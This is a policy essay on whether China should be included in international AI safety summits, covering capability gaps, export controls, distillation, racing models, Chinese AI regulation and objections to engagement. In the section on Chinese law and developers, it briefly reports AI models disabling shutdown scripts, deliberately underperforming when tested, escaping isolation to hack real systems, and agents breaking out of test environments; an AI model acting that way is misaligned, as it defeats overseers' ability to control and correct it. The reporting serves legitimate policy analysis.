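But a small percentage gap can represent a long time. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch's index and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, a difference of about 5%. OpenAI's o4-mini had reached 144.9 that April, so the 5% was equivalent to more than seven months. Measuring the gap in months is also more useful here, because it indicates how long other governments have to prepare before a Chinese developer can do what an American one has just done.

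China is much further behind in computing power. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, roughly matching the UN panel's estimate for the largest supercomputers. Despite this sevenfold difference in hardware, China's best models are so far only a few months behind. The hardware gap may matter more for how many copies of a model each country can run.

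Governments can also put too much weight on the gap. CNAS (2026), the Washington think tank where Drexel works, argued in June that they should judge Chinese AI by what it can do, not only by how far behind it is. In the example, a developer seven months behind poses roughly the same risk that the leader posed seven months ago. If the leader's models could help someone attack a bank then, the follower's can do so now. For cyberattacks, therefore, China looks much more like the developer that is level than the one that is far behind. A danger that appears only at the frontier, as loss of control might, would reach Chinese laboratories only a few months later.

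### Could outside pressure do the job instead?

The House Select Committee on China makes the best case against the premise that pressure can only delay China. It argues that the United States and its allies still control the main chokepoints, because China can't make frontier AI chips in the numbers or of the quality it needs. The committee blames this weakness for China's "lagging model capabilities" and says that gaps in the rules and their enforcement have kept Washington from making full use of it. If so, the controls may have only delayed China because nobody has applied them properly.

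*Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, an April 2026 investigation by the same House Select Committee on China, also suggests why tighter controls might not work for long. It accuses Beijing of using both legal and illegal means to gain control of every part of the AI industry, including the chips. Controls give China a stronger reason to do that. One result may be LongCat 2.0, which the food-delivery company Meituan released in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). By the end of the month it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Popularity there partly reflects price, so its ranking does not prove that Chinese chips can produce a frontier model, but they can evidently produce a useful one.

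*Two Loops* (2026), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes the controls as constraining China "to some extent". The commission believes that China's open models help it compensate, The News reported, because companies that use them in factories and logistics generate data that developers can use to improve them.

Developers can also make up for scarce chips through distillation, training one model on the answers of a stronger one. For example, Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve one of Alibaba's models. This case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation is legal and common outside China too, although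 OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

In a joint advisory (September 2026), three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from American models. The companies allegedly used a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get around regional blocks, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot, for instance, allegedly trained Kimi K3 on large amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The agencies call this practice, known as distillation, the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement" to it.

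The argument for inclusion is weaker if Chinese developers keep up through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones, because Washington could then widen the gap by cutting off their access to those outputs, without inviting China to a summit. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up as far as they had. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

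Both sides have a stake in the answer, and the public evidence does not settle it. The agencies list which models the companies copied from and for what purposes, but not how good the Chinese models would have been without copying. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves worried that relying on it too much would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A successful crackdown would be a better test. If the official is right, the Chinese lag should grow well beyond seven months once American companies close the loopholes.

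Even that would only lengthen the delay. Chinese developers would keep the models they have already trained, and so would everyone who had downloaded them. Chinese military researchers have also used American models' answers to train defence systems, according to an earlier Reuters review in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), and blocking accounts will not undo that. The evidence so far supports GovAI's "only delay", although the delay has been real and may get longer.

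### American companies that use Chinese models

Chinese developers' choices already affect people in the United States directly. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported on American companies that had adopted Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer service, coding and taking inventory (Smalley 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

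IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some idea of how heavily American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending is a very poor measure of how widely American businesses use these models.

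The chairs attribute the trend to price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and complain that American developers offer no open-weight model that competes on all three. They compare the trend to the use of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to help remove from American networks. A model is harder to trace than a radio mast because anyone can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

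This supports the premise that harm can cross borders. If a Chinese developer carelessly leaves a hidden flaw in a model, American customers may end up using it, and Washington can't inspect how the developer trained the model. But this is weaker support for inviting China to a summit, because the American government can restrict what American companies install without asking Beijing. The chairs' five sets of recommendations are about building American alternatives, tracking which models are in use, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit copying and working with allies. Talks with China matter more for risks that no single government can control, such as a criminal in a third country downloading the same model.

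### When can talking change what a rival does?

Talks with China might not help even if its developers are close behind the leaders, their models could harm other countries, and pressure won't stop them. Each government may still be better off rushing AI development, whatever the other does. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can separate the cases where talks are useless from those where they might work.

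In this example, two states each choose to be careful or to rush. Each number is the value the first state places on a result, and the second state's values mirror these.

| | The other state is careful | The other state rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 4 | 1 |
| Rush | 5 or 3 | 2 |

Both states prefer being careful together (a payoff of 4) to rushing together (2). Being careful alone is the worst result for a state, because its rival gets ahead and the danger remains. Whether both are careful then depends on how much a state gains by rushing alone.

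If rushing while the rival is careful is worth 5, perhaps because the winner would dominate the world economy, then rushing is always the better choice. It yields 5 instead of 4 if the rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival rushes. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even a state that believed its rival's promise to be careful would break its own, so talk without verification achieves nothing.

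Verification could change this. Suppose the other state is careful but would notice cheating with probability *d* and then start rushing too. The cheater can then expect 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, which is less than 4 whenever *d* is above one third. Verification doesn't need to be perfect in this example, but someone has to be able to do it.

If rushing alone is worth only 3, because a rushed system might well escape its makers' control, neither state has a reason to abandon mutual care, which is worth 4 to each. But each still has to believe that the other will be careful. If a state thinks the probability of that is *p*, being careful is worth 1 + 3*p* and rushing is worth 2 + *p*, so being careful is the better choice once *p* exceeds 50%. A summit that raised each side's confidence from 40% to 60% would therefore lead both to choose care over rushing, even without inspectors or a treaty.

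Promises alone are a poor way to produce that confidence. A state that secretly planned to rush would make the same promise, because it gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival is careful. Each government would reasonably pay more attention to what the other does at home, such as whether it makes its companies test their models, than to what its minister says in public.

Talks might also change which game the states are in. A government that thinks loss of control is science fiction will value rushing alone at 5. If its own scientists persuade it that the danger is real, that value might fall to 3, even if the rival concedes nothing. This is probably the best argument for the shared scientific assessment that China and the other Bletchley guests agreed to support. Cooperation against misuse is somewhat easier than in either version of the game, because no government gains much when criminals use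 its country's models to rob banks at home or abroad.

### Could knowing more about a rival make things worse?

Summits are supposed to help governments learn about each other, which does not always make AI safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of several teams racing to create the first very powerful AI. In the model, the danger can rise as teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

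Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it is as good as the team's own. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each team's level of safety is the best for it given what the others choose.

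For two teams with maximum enmity and μ = 2, the paper's formulas give zero risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public. Teams that don't know any capabilities can't tell whether gambling on safety is worth it. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to cut safety to stay ahead.

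Talks between rivals can still reduce risk if they reduce enmity. When each side knows the other's capabilities, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so halving the enmity does as much good as doubling the lead. Supporters of export controls can use this to argue for a longer American lead, and supporters of talks can use it to argue for better relations. If a summit made both sides' capabilities public but also halved the enmity, the risk in the two-team example would fall from 33% to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, agreeing on common aims and even merging projects.

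The warning about information also applies less to the AI summits than it first seems to, because it concerns how capable a rival is, and Epoch AI and others already publish that. The main thing governments lack is knowledge of how careful a rival is. In the model, each team infers this from its rival's incentives, and in the game with a payoff of 3, that knowledge lets both sides slow down.

The model also raises two problems for supporters of inclusion. The danger usually grows with the number of teams, rising from 42% with two teams to 67% with five if everything else stays the same. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive AI models, but a summit invites only their government, so the value of including China depends heavily on how well Beijing can control them. Gul also describes the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If so, the leader's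 closest rival is another American company, and better relations with China would do little to slow the race between them.

Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race in which only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. This assumption leaves out the main reason for inviting China, which is that a developer in second place can also do serious damage.

### Was 2023 the only chance?

Garfinkel and Heim argued for including China early. Several people at the workshop thought that the first summit might be a "unique and fleeting opportunity" to do so, for three reasons. The G7, the OECD and any meetings that Washington called would probably leave China out, while the UN would struggle to get anything done. China would be more likely to accept rules that it had helped to write. And its policy on advanced AI still had "plasticity", which might disappear as Beijing wrote its own regulations and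 took public positions.

The prediction about other venues has proved the least accurate. China has had further opportunities to join multilateral discussions, including the Paris summit and the UN's Global Dialogue, and in 2026 it negotiated directly with the United States. It is too early to tell whether Garfinkel and Heim were right to doubt the UN, since its Global Dialogue has met only once.

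The record on co-writing rules is mixed. China helped negotiate the Bletchley Declaration, then stayed out of the governments' statement in Seoul but signed the one in Paris. Britain, which founded the summit series, did not sign in Paris. Helping to write the first text did not commit either government to the later ones. Including China may still have made a difference, because nobody knows how it would have behaved if Britain had left it out in 2023. It might have ignored the summits altogether or been just as willing to sign in Paris.

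Chinese policy was already more settled in 2023 than the workshop suggested. By the time of the Bletchley summit, China had issued rules on recommendation algorithms, chatbots and synthetic images, and Horsfall thought it had moved faster on regulation than the United States, the EU or Britain. Chinese policy was probably easier to influence on extreme risks, which were the summit's subject. Fynn Heide, a GovAI researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, told the workshop that the summit could have a good influence on China, and Garfinkel and Heim pointed out that prominent Chinese academics had recently signed a public statement on the dangers of AI.

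At Bletchley, Wu Zhaohui defended the open release of AI models. Three years later, according to the House committee chairs, Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced ones. The chairs see this as a way to profit from other countries' dependence, and there is no sign that a summit influenced it. But it suggests that a major part of China's approach was still open to change long after the workshop expected the opportunity to have passed.

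## Does China take the risks of advanced AI seriously?

Inviting China to a summit achieves more if China already has its own reasons to be careful with advanced AI. Outsiders have to judge whether it does from its leaders' speeches, its laws, its companies' behaviour and its scientific work. Speeches are the weakest evidence because they require the least commitment.

Translation also makes this question harder to answer, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Officials use it for models that escape human control, for hacked servers and for chatbots that repeat banned political views. A Chinese policy on "AI safety" may therefore address quite different risks from those the delegates at Bletchley had in mind.

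### What have Chinese leaders said?

In July 2026, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first time attending in person. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Full text*, the transcript from the state news agency Xinhua).

Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German think tank on China, thought the speech was the first known time Xi had raised "loss of control" about AI specifically. In January he had mentioned it to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, but about future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, pointed out that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it as a formality. Both wrote in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions to the speech.

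Arcesati was less sure that Xi meant what Western safety researchers mean. In Chinese policy, "controllable" AI can also mean AI that the Party controls, that hackers can't break into, or that runs on domestic technology. The day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay that treated human control broadly, as preserving human judgement and power.

Immediately after his sentence about human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Chinese officials regularly use that phrase to criticise American technology restrictions. People could therefore quote the same paragraph as evidence that Beijing is worried about AI's risks or that it wants chips.

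Xi raised the subject again when he met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's security risks and ensure that people always remain in control of it. The subject now comes up at the highest level, alongside trade and Taiwan, but raising it required no concession from Xi.

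Other officials have expressed a more specific worry about American AI. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This fear is credible because it follows from China's own interests. But a fear of American AI could lead Beijing to build stronger models of its own as easily as to cooperate.

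### What does Chinese law require?

China's strictest AI rules mostly protect political control of information. Under the interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, services offered to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the state. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures don't apply to a model until a company offers it to the Chinese public, so they would not cover an accident inside a laboratory.

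The provisions on loss of control and weapons are mostly in documents with less legal force.

| Document | Legal force | Closest it comes to loss of control or weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding | No specific test for either |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Binding | The state should strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and oversight |
| Guidelines on AI agents (2026) | Regulators' guidelines | Developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour |
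| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Voluntary | Loss of control, and terrorists' access to knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Voluntary | Models that deceive testers or resist shutdown, autonomous cyberattacks and self-improving AI |

TC260, China's main standards body for AI, wrote the AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In the first version, in 2024, TC260 said it could not rule out that a future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later it added that the AI's intelligence might increase suddenly. It also recommended circuit breakers for extreme situations and keeping sensitive weapons data out of training.

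TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats some of these dangers as already present. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of isolation and hacked real systems. The last example resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The framework also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development, perhaps beyond what people can predict or control, and calls for internationally agreed principles for catastrophic risks.

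But they also call innovation the top priority, and they list foreign export controls among the safety risks, on the grounds that "individual countries" are maliciously cutting off the supply of chips and software. Even a technical document about safety includes one of Beijing's main complaints against Washington.

The framework is not law, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar, told state television that regulators could use it as a yardstick for companies, in an interview that the Hangzhou news site 杭州网 carried as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Sheehan and Singer (2025) expected China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does, in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards only four months after the framework's first version. But the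 standards that Sheehan and Singer cited as already in effect were about labelling AI-generated content, which does little to prevent a catastrophe.

Chinese officials acknowledge that testing is a weak point. Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration said in September that China urgently needed regular professional testing of models' safeguards, and checks for poisoned training data and hidden flaws in open-source components. The remarks appear in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), published by 央广网, China National Radio's website.

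China still has no general AI law. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into one, and scholars have published several drafts. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the academic debate probably has little influence on policy, and the regulator has preferred updating the framework yearly to issuing new binding rules.

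Courts may put some pressure on developers. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes a Supreme People's Court opinion under which providers of generative AI software are liable only if they were at fault. According to an official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. These standards give companies a reason to prevent foreseeable harm, but lawsuits come after the damage, which is too late for the worst risks.

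### How careful are Chinese developers?

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments through an industry alliance. These included setting up safety teams and testing their models by trying to make them misbehave. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in China and the United States. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes Singer but argues that the Party's political goals severely constrain what individual companies and scientists can do. For example, a company might be willing to test its models for weapons knowledge but have no say over what Beijing counts as safe.

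The most detailed Chinese policy on frontier risks appeared in July 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote it with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The policy sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, and it covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. It resembles the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote for themselves, but it does not bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other commercial developer.

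Chinese developers generally publish less about safety than the best American ones. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compares companies in its AI Safety Index, which scores published testing along with governance and other safety practices. These are its grades from December 2025:

| Developer | Country | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.67 |
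| OpenAI | United States | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | United States | D | 1.17 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | United States | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | China | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.98 |

The three leading American companies score well ahead of everyone else on the index, but nationality explains little of the variation among the rest. The Chinese company Zhipu, for example, scored slightly higher than Meta. The index rewards voluntary disclosure, which is less common in Chinese corporate culture, so the scores probably understate the safety work Chinese companies do in private. But a foreign government deciding whether to trust a Chinese model needs evidence it can verify, which private work doesn't provide.

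There were some signs of improvement in 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that ByteDance had created a safety department and that Moonshot had curbed the ability of its Kimi models to help with cyberattacks. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages. However, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once its weights were public. A staged release therefore only gives defenders some time to prepare.

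Concordia AI also runs its own tests of frontier models. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold. That month, Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute.

State bodies have been fairly relaxed about the risk of losing control of AI. A major state-affiliated think tank ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most had inadequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, offers safety assessments, but companies are invited to register for them, according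 to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so a careless developer can presumably decline.

### Scientists and the China AI Safety and Development Association

Chinese scientists provide some of the best evidence of real concern. By early 2024 they were publishing nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of frontier AI, much of it from 11 research groups, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). They studied, for instance, how to remove dangerous knowledge from models and how to test models for power-seeking. Scientists would be unlikely to do this much technical work merely to impress foreign diplomats. But they don't decide what the government requires or what companies release.

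Some of the most senior ones have since gained an official-looking platform. The China AI Safety and Development Association began in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit and describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its experts include Andrew Yao, the computer scientist who co-signed the paper before Bletchley, and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs.

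*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the China AI Safety and Development Association mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. The association is a coalition of existing institutions, with its address at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself, although some of its members do, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its leaders credibly claim government support, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

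A British official who wants to compare test results with a Chinese counterpart can meet the association. It cannot order a Chinese company to hand over a model, but it can introduce the official to people who have tested such models and who may have influence with ministers.

Singer and colleagues think that the experts are genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government backs them mainly to gain a part in global discussions. They trace the association's origins partly to the Bletchley summit, which senior Chinese figures attended, helping to make AI safety a respectable policy subject in China. If so, Britain's invitation may have strengthened the people in China most likely to argue for caution, whatever Beijing's reasons for accepting it.

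### Real concern or a diplomatic tool?

Those who believe the concern is real point out that much of the evidence was not aimed at foreigners. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 released version 2.0 of the framework during China's own Cybersecurity Week, instead of waiting a week for the UN General Assembly, and that the framework has led to domestic standards. In 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 Chinese and American documents, deliberately leaving out international declarations. They found at least moderate overlap between the two countries on every major category of risk except privacy. The Party also has reason to worry because an AI that escaped human control would escape the Party's control too.

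Sceptics see China's talk of safety as a way to gain standing, loosen export controls and slow a rival. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, read Xi's appearance in Shanghai as part of a push to make AI a pillar of China's geopolitical strategy. In May, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) called chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in AI talks. To a sceptic, this sounds like asking for chips in return for safety talks.

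The evidence that China is trying to slow a rival is weaker. Beijing's main complaint is that Washington is slowing China down. When Anthropic called for slower AI development in September, the state-run Global Times attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic.

Both accounts could be partly right, because a government can fear an AI disaster and still use that fear to bargain. For engagement, it matters most whether the concern is strong enough for Beijing to make sacrifices. Speeches are very weak evidence of that, and one actual sacrifice would be better evidence than many speeches. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the concern is that strong, and that Xi had a 90% chance of giving his Shanghai speech if it is and an 80% chance if it isn't. Hearing the speech should raise the observer's estimate only to 53%. Now suppose Beijing instead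 blocked a profitable Chinese model because it could help someone make a biological weapon, and that the chance of this was 30% with strong concern and 3% without it. The estimate should then rise from 50% to 91%.

China's treatment of open-weight models could be evidence of how seriously it takes AI risks. If Beijing mainly feared misuse, it would keep a dangerous model's weights from everyone, including Chinese users, whereas if it mainly feared losing its technology to competitors, it would restrict only foreigners. In July, Arcesati could not tell which fear was behind the possible restrictions that had been reported. By October, China had introduced new AI export controls, which Concordia AI did not expect to end open-weight releases. Controls that apply only to exports fit the fear of losing technology better than the fear of misuse.

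Another good sign would be if China required developers to test models for weapons knowledge and loss of control before release, especially if regulators published the results or delayed a model that failed. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release. It would also be a good sign if Beijing kept working on safety after a dispute over chips, when doing so would gain it nothing from Washington.

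China's concern about advanced AI looks real but not yet strong enough to take priority over economic growth. Experts and regulators have described the dangers in more detail each year, and some companies have begun to respond. But the binding rules still mostly cover content, and there is no clear public case of Beijing stopping a Chinese model because of catastrophic risk.

### How does the United States do on the same test?

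Judging by what its leaders say, the United States looks less concerned than China. Vice-President JD Vance said in 2025 that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told the UN that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI.

The United States agreed in May 2026 to start official talks with China on AI. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". He also said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that it would put "U.S. values" into its practices and spread them around the world. Chinese officials could easily conclude that the United States is using safety to keep its lead, just as American sceptics suspect China of using it to catch up.

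The actions of American institutions and companies are more reassuring. CAISI tests models itself, and the leading American developers publish more about their safety work than any Chinese company. At the national level, though, the United States also relies heavily on voluntary guidance, such as the risk management framework from its standards agency. Sheehan and Singer compare this framework to TC260's. In Shenzhen, according to the Chinese account, Xi talked about keeping AI under human control, while Trump suggested that the two countries cooperate more on "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

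## What are the strongest reasons to leave China out, and how are they answered?

Even people who believe that many Chinese officials and scientists worry about AI can think that inviting China's government is a mistake. Several of their reasons apply more to a treaty or a meeting between leaders than to a summit invitation.

### Does a seat make repression look respectable?

Truss did not want Britain to welcome a state that uses technology to oppress people. Air Street Press, a venture capital firm's publication, made a fuller case before the Bletchley summit, arguing that Beijing takes every opportunity to use international bodies to legitimise its repression at home and export the model. For example, China set up the World Internet Conference to promote "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state should control the internet within its borders. At the first conference, delegates found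 a draft communiqué under their hotel room doors after midnight and had until 8am to suggest changes.

Hosting China at an AI summit is especially awkward because its government uses AI for repression. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI developer, describes how state security agencies in Xinjiang have combined facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring. It adds that exports of these technologies have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. Beijing has also found the Bletchley summit useful. By October 2024, Chinese leaders were repeatedly praising its role in governing AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

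Supporters of the invitation can reply that China already has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, so sending a vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, to Bletchley Park added little to its standing. Excluding him would not have helped the people of Xinjiang either. The Carnegie analysis also found that concern about catastrophic risks has grown in China's AI community since the Bletchley summit. If the invitation contributed to that, the benefit would offset some of whatever prestige Britain gave China, although the growing concern could have other causes.

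This reply works fairly well for a minister who attends talks on technical risks, but less well for a leader, whose visit produces the pictures that state media want. It also doesn't address how inviting China affects the agenda. At Bletchley, "misuse" mainly meant the acts of criminals and terrorists, so the term did not cover what the Chinese police do. No public evidence shows that Britain chose this definition to please Beijing, and it probably suited Western security agencies too. But any host that wants China's signature has a reason to avoid discussing state surveillance.

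### Could attendance help Chinese spies?

The threat behind this objection is real. Chatham House noted before Bletchley that the heads of the British and American security services had made an unprecedented joint appearance in 2022 to warn about China. Britain and its allies had also blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the 2021 attack on Microsoft's Exchange email software. Air Street Press wrote that British universities had unintentionally hired staff from Chinese defence conglomerates. A summit delegate can meet researchers, learn which dangers other governments are testing for, and follow up later, but is unlikely to leave with a secret document.

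The US government already takes precautions against this risk. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, American officials told the whole delegation to throw away anything they had received or bought there, according to *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026), an analysis for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Harding sees this as a sign of deep and justified mistrust. But Trump still went, and took more than a dozen chief executives with him. If Washington thinks precautions are enough in Beijing, they should be easier to arrange at a summit where the host government controls the building.

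The known routes by which American technology reaches China also have nothing to do with summits, so cancelling an invitation would not close them. Anthropic describes a case in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips. Chinese companies have reportedly trained leading models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy the output of American models.

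No government has publicly traced a leak to an AI summit, though spies who succeeded would be unlikely to reveal it. The reply largely succeeds for speeches and general roundtables, but it does not cover working groups that compare methods for testing particular models. The danger there depends on the research topic, as a later section explains.

### Will China sign and then cheat?

Truss predicted that China would not keep its word, but she did not add that cheating does the most damage if everyone else keeps the agreement and falls behind. *AI Dialogue with China*, written just before the Beijing summit for the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, makes this argument with two historical cases.

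The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without limits, after the others had spent years planning their navies around the treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. The institute argues that cheating was easy and hard to detect in both cases, and that an AI agreement would be worse because nobody can count dangerous capabilities the way inspectors once counted warship tonnage.

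Critics also point to China's record. McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. McGuire led US policy on AI and China in the Biden White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Air Street Press raised a related worry about honesty after accidents, citing work by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley on China's "disaster amnesia", which includes a four-month cover-up of the SARS outbreak in 2002. If a government hides accidents from its own public, other countries could put little trust in its promise to report AI accidents.

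The historical cases support the objection less than they first appear to. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention, so the United States did not disarm because of the treaty. Japan's navy minister accepted the 1922 limits largely because Japan could not afford to outbuild the Americans, so the treaty also restrained Japan, which later left it. Democracies do not always keep to the agreements they sign, either. The United States has twice announced its withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. It did so openly, however, and a free press and courts make secret cheating harder in the United States than in China.

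The main reply to the fear that China will cheat is that countries that keep their commitments from an AI summit have given up almost nothing. The Bletchley Declaration contains no limits on development, so a government that kept every word of it would lose no ground to one that ignored it. The R Street Institute more or less agrees. It favours continuous talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels, and opposes only binding limits. This answers the objection, but it also means that China gave up little by signing. Anyone who wants the summits to produce real limits on AI will have to answer the objection again, and will then need a way to check compliance.

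### Will Beijing use safety talks to weaken export controls?

McGuire's main argument is that China uses AI safety talks to bargain for the technology it needs to catch up. His evidence comes from the 2024 Geneva meeting, the only official US-China AI dialogue under Biden. The US sent technical experts to discuss the greatest shared risks, and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the meeting in much the same way, although it is more favourable to new talks. According to an account in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, China at first had no interest in talks, partly because it was unhappy about the controls.

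An American president might also weaken the controls without an explicit bargain, by delaying new restrictions to keep relations friendly. Something like this may have happened in 2026. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Trump's remark is probably the best evidence for the objection, since it comes from the president.

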